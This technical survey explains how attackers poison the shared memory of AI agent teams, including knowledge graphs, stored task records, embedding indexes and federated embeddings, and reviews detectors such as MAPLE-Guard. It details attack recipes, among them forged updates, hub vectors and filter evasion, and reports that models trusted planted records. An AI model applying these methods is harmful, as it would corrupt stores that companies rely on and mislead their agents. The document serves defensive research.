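GraphRAG resisted the older attack better than plain text search did. The model that builds the graph sometimes leaves out a false statement, especially when it reads the true one alongside it. Retrieval also favours entities with many links, so it is less likely to return a newly invented connection, which has few links around it. To overcome this, the new attack adds claims that support the false relation, which raised its success by 40 to 60%.

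The first and last columns are close, so a graph seems to be about as easy to poison as plain text once the attacker adapts to it. The attacker gains efficiency, since each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average and the attack needed 16 to 32% less text per question. The reduction is modest because the supporting claims also take up space. Accuracy on other questions stayed at 100%, so testing the system on unrelated subjects would not reveal the attack.

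These rates count any wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the system might have made without the attack. In a separate test that counted only one particular wrong answer as a success, the attack still succeeded on 74 to 95% of questions. The paper's headline figure of 98% comes from tests in which the attacker knew the graph.

Some attackers can read the graph and add to it but can't edit or delete anything, like a volunteer contributor to a public graph. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one false triple linking Manchester to England leads a system to place the filming of *Manchester by the Sea* in the United Kingdom. The researchers added at most 20 triples per question to graphs that averaged about 4,200 triples. The share of questions with an exactly correct set of answers fell from 45.8% to 8.9% for the most vulnerable of four systems,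 and by between 6 and 24 percentage points for the other three. Adding 20 random false triples lowered the most vulnerable system's share only to 40.9%.

The fall to 8.9% overstates the damage, because a response with even one extra wrong answer fails the exact-match test. The same system still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6% of the questions, down from 85.9%. It often listed the attacker's answers next to the correct ones, which is less harmful when a person reads the list than when an agent acts on it.

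### Forged updates

A false claim that contradicts an established one may get a contradiction link or lose to the better-supported claim. Attackers can avoid this by presenting the false claim as a later development. "Norvik uses account A until 1 June" and "Norvik uses account B from 1 June" are compatible, so a contradiction test does not flag them. Liang and colleagues found that false dates like these contributed more to their attack's success than any other feature of its wording. Removing the dates lowered the success rate by 18.3 percentage points on average.

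*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole attack on this idea. The planted text describes how a true fact supposedly changed step by step into the false one. Because the text mentions the true fact, the model that builds the graph connects the false claim to genuine entities, and a search that finds the old fact tends to find the forged update too. The attacker needs slightly more access than in the previous study, because they first ask the system the target question to learn its current answer.

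Chen and colleagues tested their attack on three sets of questions and counted a success only when the system gave the attacker's chosen answer. They also retested Liang and colleagues' shared-relation attack.

| System | Forged update | Shared relation |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local search | 72.2% | 53.8% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 31.7% | 10.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 65.3% | 49.1% |
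| LightRAG, global search | 50.3% | 36.9% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.7% | 46.9% |
| Plain text search | 79.8% | 79.5% |

Local search looks at the entities and relations closest to the question. An agent would use it to find an approval limit, for example. Global search uses summaries of large parts of the graph, which a few planted sentences rarely change much. When the researchers linked the false texts for several questions so that the texts supported one another, the attack's success rate rose by less than two percentage points.

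The shared-relation attack did much worse here than in its original paper. On MuSiQue, the only question set both papers used, it still succeeded 80.2% of the time in GraphRAG's local search, compared with 89.2% originally. Most of the gap comes from the other two sets, where it succeeded 52.4% and 28.7% of the time. Because success rates vary this much with the questions, they are a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular company's store would be.

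Forged updates are hard to rule out because the newest claim is usually right, as it was in the benchmark used to test StateFuse. A store that gave recent claims less weight would be harder to attack this way, but it would also keep using old addresses, prices and limits after they had changed.

### Agents that query a corrupted graph

A member with write permission can add false claims to the graph directly, without having to get a document past a model. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) examined a working graph of 42 million nodes that describes a large body of software, including which functions call which. Agents reached it through a shared database login that didn't distinguish between users, so any session that could query the graph could also change it.

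The researchers added three records that described a nonexistent safety check on user input. Before that, an agent that was asked about the check had correctly answered that it could not confirm one. Afterwards, the agent found the false records, followed the links between them and concluded that the program appeared to be protected.

They then tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 30 trials each. The search tool in these trials always returned the same false records and didn't use the large graph. A repeat with a live database gave almost identical results.

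| Condition | Models | Trials in which the model accepted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Competent forgery, yes-or-no question | 9 | 269 of 269 |
| Competent forgery, open-ended question | 3 | 3%, 7% and 55% |
| Forgery with mistakes in its context | 3 | 15 to 32% |
| Forgery with a suspicious name | 3 | 0% |
| Records recommending visibly insecure code | 3 | 0 to 20% |

One further trial timed out. The 269 acceptances include six hedged answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and without them that model's rate is 80%.

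The first row shows that models believe a well-made forgery when it is the only evidence and the question asks for a verdict. The Correlated Promotion Benchmark had a similar result for false claims that nothing in the store contradicted. But the models rejected clumsy forgeries and recognised most of the bad code. When a second tool showed that the safety check was missing from the source files, at most 25% of answers still relied on the graph. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't test people, who might also accept a plausible record from a trusted database.

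Changing an existing record worked as well as adding a new one. The researchers altered a real function's properties to mark a security flaw as fixed. Three models accepted the altered record in 97 to 100% of trials, even when they were given the values from before and after the change. Software records change all the time, so the models treated the edit as an ordinary update.

The way a claim reaches the model can also affect whether the model accepts it. GPT-5.1 rejected the false records every time they appeared as text in the user's message but accepted them every time a tool returned them. A company that tests its agents by pasting false claims into messages could therefore wrongly conclude that the agents are safe.

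### Insiders who help the team succeed

Some teams of agents save records of successful tasks in memory and consult them when a similar task comes up. A malicious member can plant false claims in these records without direct access to the memory. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested teams of three agents that debated each question for two rounds and then voted. In up to three earlier tasks, the malicious agent answered correctly but added a false note about a future question. The team succeeded, so the system stored the whole discussion, including the note.

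The table shows how often the team switched from a correct answer to the attacker's answer when every agent ran GPT-5.4-nano. MMLU-Pro contains reasoning problems, TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, and MedMCQA has medical exam questions.

| Method | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two earlier attacks, during the debate only | 3.6% | 18.1% | 9.0% |
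| Same false note, stated only in the debate | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Note in a stored record, attacker absent from the debate | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Note in a stored record, attacker present | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence that storage makes a claim more persuasive. The agents mostly rejected the note when a colleague stated it, but often followed it when it came from a record of past success, even after the attacker was gone. In one case, an agent calculated the correct price of $4,210.78 and then chose $4,738.42 because it followed the stored note. The team's earlier success showed only that its final answer had been right, yet the agents trusted everything in the record.

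The full attack succeeded in 88 to 93% of cases with a larger model, Gemma4-31B, even though that model was better at rejecting false arguments in the debate. A model that resists false arguments from other agents therefore won't necessarily resist false records. The attack was less effective against G-Memory, which organises past work and returns one full record along with some general lessons. GPT-5.4-nano teams using G-Memory gave the attacker's answer in 22 to 40% of cases. The rate was lower mainly because the search found a poisoned record only about half the time.

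The experiment gave the attacker several advantages. The attacker knew the target question in advance, and the system stored a record only after comparing the team's answer with an answer key, which few companies have. The memory also started empty and held at most ten records. If three of ten records are notes planted at random, there is a 70.8% chance that at least one is among the three records most similar to the target question. With 1,000 records, the chance would be 0.9%. Ahn and Chang's attacker chose tasks on related subjects, which raised the chance in the ten-record memory to 96%. The same tactic would help in a larger memory, but the planted notes would compete with many more genuine records.

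### Users who can only ask questions

Even an ordinary user, who has the least access, can plant false claims. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack on agents that save their past responses as examples. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to produce and save misleading reasoning. When another user asks something related, the agent may retrieve that record and repeat the error. The attack depends on users sharing a memory. Letting old records fade gives little protection, because the attacker can plant a new one just before the victim's question.

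MINJA reportedly achieved an injection success rate above 95% and an attack success rate of about 70%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) re-examines the attack in agents that help doctors search patients' records, and argues that the original conditions were too favourable to the attacker. A memory in real use accumulates many legitimate queries, retrieves a varying number of records and serves many people. Each of these differences probably affects the attack success rate more than the injection rate. An attacker may still get a record saved nearly every time, but that record must outrank genuine ones on the same subject before it can mislead anyone.

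### What replication adds

Once a false claim is in one replica, it spreads to the others the same way a true one does. In this example, the line between the two offices fails for 45 minutes soon after the forged letter arrives.

| Time | Toronto replica | Lisbon replica |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | agent reads the letter and stores account B | account A |
| 09:01 | account B | update arrives: account B |
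| 09:15 | line fails | line fails |
| 09:20 | account B | finance agent phones Norvik and restores account A |
| 09:30 | purchasing agent pays an invoice to account B | account A |
| 10:00 | line returns; correction arrives: account A | account A |

Both replicas worked correctly throughout and would have handled a genuine change of account the same way. The correction had no priority over the false claim and reached Toronto after the money had gone.

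Replication can also bring a deleted claim back. If someone in Toronto erases account B from the local copy without recording a removal, the next comparison of digests will restore it from Lisbon. In an observed-remove set, the claim survives even a recorded removal if an agent at a third replica has read the same letter and stored its own copy of the claim, which the remover hasn't seen.

Rules that make removal stronger can also help an attacker. StateFuse retracts by content, so an attacker with permission to retract could remove Norvik's real account and keep it from returning. Under last-writer-wins, a writer can date a false claim far in the future so that it overrides honest corrections. The replicas still converge in both cases.

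Each replica that admits claims gives an attacker another chance to plant a false one. Suppose five replicas check documents independently and each catches a forged letter nine times out of ten. If an attacker sends the letter to all five, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Replication then copies the letter's false claims to the others. If all five use the same model for the check, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the attacker's chance of success may be closer to 10%.

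### Laboratory results and real attacks

All the success rates above come from researchers' own tests. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues wrote to a graph in daily use, but they added only 19 records, all for scenarios that needed new ones, and removed them afterwards. Ahn and Chang never put their false notes into a deployed system.

There is some evidence of attacks on agents' memories outside the laboratory. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues compare ten kinds of attack and list one, AI memory poisoning, as already in use. They cite a Microsoft report on attackers who planted lasting instructions in AI systems' memories. This is persistent prompt injection, not the planting of false facts in a graph. They class earlier attacks on knowledge graphs, including the shared-relation attack and KEPo, as laboratory work.

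None of these studies documents a criminal planting false claims in a graph that several agents share. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a planted claim can look exactly like an honest error. A company that finds a wrong approval limit will probably correct it and assume an agent misread the handbook. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues examined only one graph, but they judged from public documentation that another software-analysis product met all five conditions for their attack, including shared write access and no check against the original source. They judged that three more products met the conditions at least partly.

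## How poisoned vectors distort a shared embedding space

A false claim can mislead an agent only if a search returns it. An attacker who can write to the embedding index can plant vectors that turn up in searches on many different subjects. How far the damage spreads depends on how the store gets its vectors.

- With a fixed encoder, which handles each text separately, a bad vector changes which claims a search returns, but every other vector stays where it was, and deleting the bad one repairs the index.
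- In a jointly trained space, where vectors depend on one another, a bad update also moves the vectors of other entities, and deleting its source doesn't move them back until someone retrains the space.

### Why one vector can be close to everything

Attacks on a fixed encoder exploit the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, where the vectors of unrelated texts are often nearly at right angles. Suppose a store holds n vectors of length 1, each exactly at right angles to all the others. Any two of them are √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41, apart. Let c be their centre, meaning their average. For any stored vector x,

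‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(x · c) + ‖c‖² = 1 − 2/n + 1/n = 1 − 1/n.

With 100 unit vectors at right angles to each other, each one is 0.995 from the centre and 1.41 from every other vector, so a vector planted at the centre becomes the nearest neighbour of all 100. Such a point is called a hub, and hubness is the tendency of a few points to be near neighbours of very many others. The same thing happens when a search uses cosines, because the centre has a cosine of 1/√n, or 0.1, with each stored vector, while the stored vectors have a cosine of 0 with each other. This small difference is enough to place the planted vector above the other stored vectors, because a search ranks results by similarity regardless of how large the gaps are.

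Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, but a similar argument holds. If x and the stored vectors all have length 1, and c is the average of the stored vectors, then the average cosine between x and the stored vectors is x · c = ‖c‖ cos(x, c). The length of c is below 1 unless all the stored vectors point the same way, so when the average cosine is positive, x is more similar to the centre, c, than to the stored vectors on average. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this difference to be 0.23 or 0.24 with three text models.

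A highly relevant claim can still rank above a vector planted at the centre. In the first section's example, the question about a laptop order had a cosine of 0.96 with the approval limit, which corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 · 0.96), or 0.28. That is much closer than a planted vector at distance 1. But if the agent asks for ten results and only one or two claims are that relevant, planted vectors can take the other places.

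A single centre becomes less effective as the store grows, because more questions then have a close neighbour among the stored claims. Attackers can get around this by dividing the vectors into small clusters and using the centre of each. When Li and colleagues formed clusters of about 100 vectors, the centre was closer than any stored vector in over 84% of cases by distance and over 74% by cosine, regardless of the store's size. They also found that the areas around these centres are almost empty, so few stored vectors there compete with planted ones for retrieval.

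### The Black-Hole attack

Li and colleagues built an attack that exploits this property. The attacker obtains a set of vectors, groups them into clusters, places new vectors very close to each cluster's centre and attaches any text to them. The attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask.

The researchers planted vectors equal to about 1% of the store. When they placed these around one overall centre, the planted vectors took roughly 30% of the places in the top ten results. Placing them around more than 3,000 cluster centres raised the share to roughly 80% according to the researchers' summary, but their detailed results reach that level only on HotpotQA. The table gives the range across three text models when the database compared each question with every stored vector.

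| Question set | Top-ten places taken by planted vectors | Questions with at least one planted result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 30–55% | 46–72% |

The paper's main result is that the attack reached up to 94.4% of queries. This figure, from the last column, includes queries where only one of the ten results was planted. The rate was higher with a faster, approximate search (95.3%) and on one public dataset (98.7%).

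One percent seems to be enough because, in a cluster of 1,000 vectors, it amounts to ten planted vectors, which can fill a result list of ten. Raising the share to 1.5% added less than half a percentage point. At 0.1%, planted vectors still took 41% of places on HotpotQA, but only 15% on MS MARCO and 17% on Natural Questions.

#### What the attacker needs

| Material for finding the centres | Top-ten places taken |
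|---|---|
| All the store's vectors | 30–77%, as above |
| A tenth of the store's vectors | 62% on HotpotQA, 26% on Natural Questions, 19% on MS MARCO |
| Public collections of questions, encoded with the store's own model | over 30% on 10 of 14 question sets, and 98% on one |
| A public dataset that comes with ready-made vectors | 71–76% on three datasets |

The third method doesn't use the store's vectors, but it did better than the first on six of the 14 sets. Questions tend to lie in a different part of the space from the documents that answer them, so a vector in the middle of many questions is likely to be close to new ones. The method did poorly on four sets in which the model gave questions and documents very similar vectors.

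All four methods require someone to put raw vectors into the index. In the first three, the attacker needs write access to do this, while in the fourth, the victim downloads a poisoned dataset and imports its vectors unchecked. The results don't cover an outsider who can only send text, such as a letter or a web page, because the store's own model would compute the vector from that text. The outsider would have to find wording whose vector fell near a centre, which the study didn't attempt.

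At the purchasing company, the danger would come from an agent with write access to the index or, if the offices exchanged vectors instead of text, from a Byzantine replica.

#### What agents would notice

Planted vectors displace useful claims, but they're less suited to delivering a particular lie. A forged bank account for Norvik would look odd in an answer about canteen hours. An attacker can partly solve this by placing a vector at the centre of the cluster of purchasing claims and attaching text about payments.

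Li and colleagues tested a question-answering system on a poisoned store and scored its answers by how much they overlapped with the correct ones. The score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue. The answers got worse, but these scores don't measure whether the system repeated what the attacker had written.

### Why the tested defences fell short

One group of defences transforms all the vectors to reduce hubness, and another looks for suspicious vectors and removes them. Before any defence, across the three question sets and with the same text model, planted vectors took 53 to 77% of places when the attacker had used the store's own vectors, and 39 to 93% when the attacker had used public questions.

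| Defence | Places still taken by planted vectors | Recall of genuine results |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise the numbers in each vector | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Subtract the average vector and rescale to length 1 | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| Rearrange the vectors to spread them evenly (noHub) | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| Remove vectors that too many searches return, attack from the store's vectors | 2–7% | 95–96% |
| The same filter, attack from public questions | 17–92% | 95–96% |

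The first method made matters worse on all three question sets. The second stopped most of the attack but lost between a quarter and two fifths of the genuine results. The third left the search barely working.

The filter in the last two rows uses a small sample of stored vectors as test queries and counts how often each vector in the store is retrieved. It removes any vector whose count is more than twice the median among vectors retrieved at least once. This works well when the attacker has built the planted vectors from the store's own, because they then sit in the middle of the samples. Vectors built from public questions sit elsewhere, so the test queries rarely retrieve them. On HotpotQA, the filter reduced their share only from 93% to 92%.

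SeCon-RAG, an existing defence that flags vectors close to cluster centres, failed against the second kind of attack for the same reason. It caught 13.5% of the planted vectors, compared with 98.3% in the first kind. The obvious remedy, which Li and colleagues didn't try, is to test with questions that agents have actually asked. This would test the right part of the space, but it might also remove popular claims, such as the approval limit.

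TrustRAG, another existing defence, divides the ten results of each search into two groups and discards the more tightly packed one. It flagged 73.7% of planted results in the first kind of attack and 58.3% in the second. But when nearly eight of the ten results are planted, even the higher rate leaves about two planted results alongside one to three genuine ones. The planted vectors also remain in the store, where later searches can retrieve them.

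Checking the text doesn't help much either, because the attacker chooses it after placing the vector and can make it fluent and plausible. However, the attacker can't easily make the text match the vector. Li and colleagues accept that re-encoding every document with a new model would remove the attack, but they consider this too expensive to do often. Their own estimates suggest that most stores could afford to do it regularly. For 138 million documents, they estimate that it would cost 166 dollars with a cheap commercial model or 1,079 dollars with a better one, and take several hours.

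A store can guard against planted vectors without a new model. It can accept only text and compute every vector itself, or it can re-encode a sample of existing claims and compare the results with the stored vectors. Any planted vector in the sample would differ from the recomputed one by more than rounding error, unless its text encodes to the same place. This is another reason for offices to exchange claims as text.

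### How false triples move a trained vector

When vectors come from training on the graph, an attacker can move an entity's vector by adding or deleting ordinary triples, without writing to the index, so encoding a claim again doesn't help. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of this attack.

In the earlier TransE example, Norvik was at (0, 0) and scored 0 for being based in Oslo and −2 for Bergen, which lay 2 units above Oslo. Suppose an attacker wants Bergen to score highest. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker works out which way to move Norvik's vector, here upwards, and then looks for false triples that would fit better after the move. Suppose Norvik's target position is (0, 2.4), the vector for "delivers from" is (0, 1), the harbour depot is at (0, 3.4) and the airport depot is at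 (0, 1).

| Possible false triple | Score with Norvik at (0, 0) | Score with Norvik at (0, 2.4) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik delivers from the harbour depot | −2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Norvik delivers from the airport depot | 0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

When the attacker adds the first triple, training moves Norvik's vector towards the position where that triple fits. The triple contains neither Oslo nor Bergen, so someone who checks only the claims about Norvik's location will find nothing wrong.

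The more genuine facts there are about Norvik, the less a false one moves it. Suppose each genuine fact fits best when Norvik is at (0, 0), training minimises the total squared error, and the other vectors don't move. With k genuine facts and one false one, Norvik ends up at (0, 2.4/(k + 1)).

| Genuine facts about Norvik | Norvik's position | Score for Oslo | Score for Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|
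| 1 | (0, 1.2) | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0.8) | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 9 | (0, 0.24) | −0.24 | −1.76 |

One false triple is enough to rank Bergen first only when a single genuine fact opposes it. New suppliers and rarely mentioned people are therefore the easiest targets. An attacker can also delete genuine facts about an entity to make its position easier to shift. In a shared store, an agent with permission to retract claims could do this.

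Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on 100 true facts left out of training. They counted how often the correct entity ranked in the top ten before and after the attack. The results below are for TransE. WN18 is a graph of word meanings, and FB15K is a graph of general knowledge with more facts per entity.

| Attack | WN18: changes per target | WN18: correct in top ten | FB15K: changes per target | FB15K: correct in top ten |
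|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete facts about the entity | 1 | 70% → 26% | 4 | 49% → 37% |
| Add facts about the entity | 6 | 70% → 53% | 8 | 49% → 42% |
| Delete facts about its neighbours | 5 | 70% → 68% | 20 | 49% → 44% |
| Add facts about its neighbours | 20 | 70% → 67% | 60 | 49% → 47% |

Deleting one well-chosen fact did more damage than adding six, but deleting a random fact had almost no effect on WN18.

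The last two rows show an indirect attack, in which the attacker changes facts about another entity to affect the target through the links between them. The attacker can start several links away from the target, where a defender is unlikely to look, but the experiments tested only direct neighbours. Even at that distance the effect was small. Random changes shifted the same measure by as much as five points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Each entity along the way has other facts that hold its vector in place, which weakens the effect at every step.

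### Attacks with less knowledge and wider effects

Early attacks required the attacker to know the trained model. Later work relaxed this requirement or made harmful triples easier to find. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021) uses regularities such as composition, where two relations in sequence imply a third, to narrow down millions of possible triples. *MaSS* (2023) is designed to work without knowledge of the model and to keep the false facts semantically plausible.

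*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on systems that answer multi-step questions by moving through a trained embedding space, such as from a symptom to a diagnosis and then to a treatment. The attacker didn't know the exact model and had only 50% to 70% of the graph's facts. The attacker trained a substitute model on those facts and used it to choose false facts about the entities in the targeted questions.

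In the medical test, the attacker tried to make "throat lozenges" the treatment in every question that mentioned a sore throat. With false facts alone, lozenges reached the top five answers in 86% of these questions, up from 10%. In five other tests, the attacker's answer reached the top five in 37 to 62% of targeted questions, up from 5% or less. Reaching the paper's headline rate of 97% also required misleading evidence in the questions themselves.

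Accuracy on other questions fell by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the attacker chose facts to avoid affecting those questions. By contrast, the Black-Hole attack disrupts searches on almost any subject and would be much easier to notice.

An attacker may also just want to make the whole space less reliable. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) added about 27,000 false triples to a graph, equal to 10% of its size, and compared carefully chosen triples with random ones. With the embedding method TransE, the correct entity ranked in the top ten in 48.2% of cases without false triples, 44.3% with random ones and 42.3% with chosen ones, so the random triples did about two thirds as much damage as the chosen ones. With one of the other embedding methods, random triples did slightly more damage than chosen ones, and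 with another they did none.

These random triples reasonably approximate the errors from careless document extraction, although real mistakes tend to follow patterns. Agents that add honest errors to a graph could degrade its embeddings nearly as much as an attacker who adds the same number of triples. In *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo (2024) reviewed the field and found that research had concentrated on deliberate attacks and mostly neglected noise and change over time.

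### A bad update in joint training

In federated methods such as FedE, described earlier, a malicious party can't add a false triple to another party's private graph, but it can still send false vectors for the server to average. *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) describes an attack that makes a chosen victim predict particular false facts:

1. The attacker infers which relations the victim's private graph contains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already found that shared entity vectors can reveal whether a private graph links two entities by a given relation.
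2. The attacker trains a separate model on data that includes the false facts.
3. Over several rounds, the attacker sends gradually adjusted updates, and the server passes their effect on to the victim as part of the average.

The attack's best reported result was with TransE on a graph of word meanings, where it succeeded every time and barely changed performance on the normal task. The victim could check every triple in its own graph and find none that are false, because the false facts exist only in the positions of the vectors.

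#### Averages and medians

Averaging is vulnerable because one party can move the mean as far as it likes. Suppose ten parties each send one number, such as a single entry of Norvik's vector. Nine honest parties send 1 and the tenth sends −19. The mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so one party has reversed the sign. An attacker who can guess the sum S of the other parties' values can produce any mean m by sending 10m − S.

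Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values.

| Rule | Result for nine values of 1 and one of −19 |
|---|---|
| Mean | −1 |
| Median | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest value | 1 |
| Mean after limiting each value to between −2 and 2 | 0.7 |

For whole vectors, the last rule becomes norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a set limit. *Entente* (2025) tested it on a related task, in which several organisations jointly train a model to detect intrusions from their network logs. One compromised participant tried to make the model overlook its malicious connections. Without norm bounding, far more of those connections escaped detection, or the training couldn't finish.

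The median's perfect result in the table depends on the honest parties agreeing exactly. If they send 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, their median is 1. Adding the attacker's −19 lowers the median of all ten to 0.95. That shift is small, but an attacker who pulls in the same direction over many rounds of training may cause a larger one, although honest retraining between rounds works against this. The median also fails completely if attackers control more than half of the values.

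That last condition is easier to meet in knowledge graphs because FedE's server averages an entity's vector only over the parties that have that entity. If only the victim and the attacker have Norvik, the median of 1 and −19 is the same as their mean, −9, and the eight other honest parties provide no protection. With three parties, the median can withstand one attacker. A server could refuse to combine vectors for entities that fewer than three parties have, but those parties would learn nothing from each other about those entities.

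#### When the outlier is honest

Suppose the tenth party is an honest company that also buys medical equipment from Norvik, while the other nine know Norvik only as a seller of laptops. Training on the medical contracts moves the tenth company's value to −19. The ten numbers are the same as before, so the median is again 1, and the shared vector doesn't reflect what the tenth company knows. Norm bounding would preserve some of that company's influence, but an attacker who submitted the same value would have just as much.

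This is a serious drawback because joint training is useful mainly when the parties know different things. If all ten companies had the same facts about Norvik, their vectors would be easier to protect, but sharing them would achieve little. Taking the median of each number separately can also produce a vector that is useful to none of the parties. For example, if three parties send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), they get back (0, 0, 0).

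The tenth company can keep its own version of the vector for its own questions, so its agents don't have to lose what they know, but the other nine won't benefit from it. To determine whether an unusual update reflects real contracts or an attack, the server would need the claims behind it and their sources, but the parties chose federated training to avoid sharing those.

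## How false and malicious updates are detected

Every method of detecting false updates relies on signals that tend to accompany false claims, such as an unfamiliar source, a contradiction or a writer with a bad record, rather than measuring truth directly. Honest changes produce the same signals, and they are usually far more common than attacks. A server that receives an unusual vector, for example, can't distinguish an attack from honest new information.

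### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose agents write a million claims, of which 1,000 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious claims and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms (about 9%) are correct, and a person would need 365 hours to check them all at two minutes each. A better catch rate would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 1,000 malicious claims, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

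A second check with the same accuracy, run only on the flagged claims, would leave about 903 true alarms and 100 false ones. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. When Norvik really changes banks, the new account number is unfamiliar, contradicts the old claim and comes from a letter nobody has seen before, so several checks may all wrongly flag it.

Concentrating on the claims that could do the most damage probably helps more. If 2,000 of the million writes change a payment account and 100 of those are malicious, the same detector raises 95 true alarms and 19 false ones. Someone could phone all 114 suppliers to check. The false-alarm rate might be higher for these claims, since they are all changes, but malicious writes are 50 times as common among them as among all writes.

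Deshmukh and Das state in *MemShield* that no existing defence for agent memory guarantees a limit on false alarms that holds when the language model changes, so developers can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured with one model will hold for another. Tightening a filter can also have uneven effects. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) varied how readily a memory admits new records, using 11 models, and found that usefulness and risk changed nonlinearly.

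### Recorded lineage

Lineage can show that a claim has no source or rests on a document the company has withdrawn. Admission rules that count independent sources also use lineage. Lineage details such as who wrote a batch of claims and when can also reveal a coordinated attack, and Deshmukh and Das use this signal.

Honest updates often have an unfamiliar lineage too. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source and a risk score. The score rises when the text contains phrases such as "from now on" or mentions a domain, contact or vendor that the system hasn't seen before, so every genuine new supplier would raise it. An attacker who took over Norvik's real mailbox could send a false letter with an accurate lineage and not raise the score, provided the letter avoided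 the listed phrases.

#### MAPLE-Guard

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that relies heavily on lineage. It is designed for teams of agents that have private memories and can promote items to a shared memory. The detector gives each item a risk score between 0 and 1, which is a weighted sum of eight signals.

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Kind of source, and whether anyone has verified the item | 0.24 |
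| Signs that agents have passed the item on | 0.20 |
| Text that vouches for itself | 0.14 |
| Text that tells agents to reuse or prioritise it | 0.14 |
| Text that favours one option, A to E, of a multiple-choice question | 0.12 |
| Trigger phrases | 0.10 |
| Share of retrieved items that give the same answer option | 0.04 |
| Distrust of the writer | 0.02 |

Fixed rules and word lists compute all eight, with no language model involved. The guard then checks an item at four points:

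1. Writing. The guard rejects secrets such as passwords, quarantines risky items and adds a warning to some others. A score of 0.50 leads to quarantine if the source or lineage signal is also high.
2. Retrieval. It blocks items that score 0.48 or more for the current question.
3. Promotion to shared memory. The limit drops to 0.34, and the guard refuses any item still marked as external, whatever its score.
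4. Reuse by another agent. It checks that the item is active and that the agent has access.

After each task, every item the agents used gains 0.03 of trust if the task succeeded and loses 0.05 if it failed. This assigns blame crudely, because a false claim gains trust when the agents used it but succeeded for other reasons.

Under the published rules, the forged letter with Norvik's new account gets a source signal of 0.85, with 0.45 for coming from an external source and 0.40 for the external mark. If nothing else looks suspicious and the writer has the default trust of 0.5, the total is 0.24 · 0.85 + 0.02 · 0.5, or 0.21. That is below every limit, so the score alone wouldn't stop a purchasing agent from saving and using the claim. If the letter vouched for itself in one of the listed phrases, a separate rule would quarantine it. The promotion rule would keep the claim out of shared memory,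 but it would also keep out a genuine letter until someone verified it.

Xiong and colleagues tested the guard on teams of eight agents, three of them attackers, using five combinations of benchmark and attack. They measured harm as the share of honest agents' final outputs for which the agent had retrieved poisoned memory and failed the task.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-122B: harm without → with guard | Gemma-4-31B: harm without → with guard |
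|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 51.4% → 0.3% | 75.1% → 5.8% |
| Long chat histories (LongMemEval) | 38.2% → 0.9% | 67.8% → 0.7% |
| Choosing actions in apps (AppWorld) | 34.7% → 0.2% | 68.8% → 0.0% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 37.7% → 23.6% | 28.7% → 21.8% |
| Tool use (InjectAgent) | 20.6% → 4.9% | 84.4% → 56.1% |

The share of tasks completed correctly rose in all ten cases, by 3.6 to 71.2 percentage points. PIGuard, a simpler filter that only screens retrieved text, did much better than the guard on the last benchmark with Gemma, cutting harm to 32.3%. The guard had little effect in larger teams. With 50 agents, it reduced harm from 24.3% to 21.8%.

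Runs without an attacker give indirect evidence of false alarms, because needless blocking should reduce success. In these runs, the guard's effect on success ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7.0. This suggests that the guard does little harm to usefulness on these tasks, but a team can still succeed when the guard has quarantined many true items that the team didn't need.

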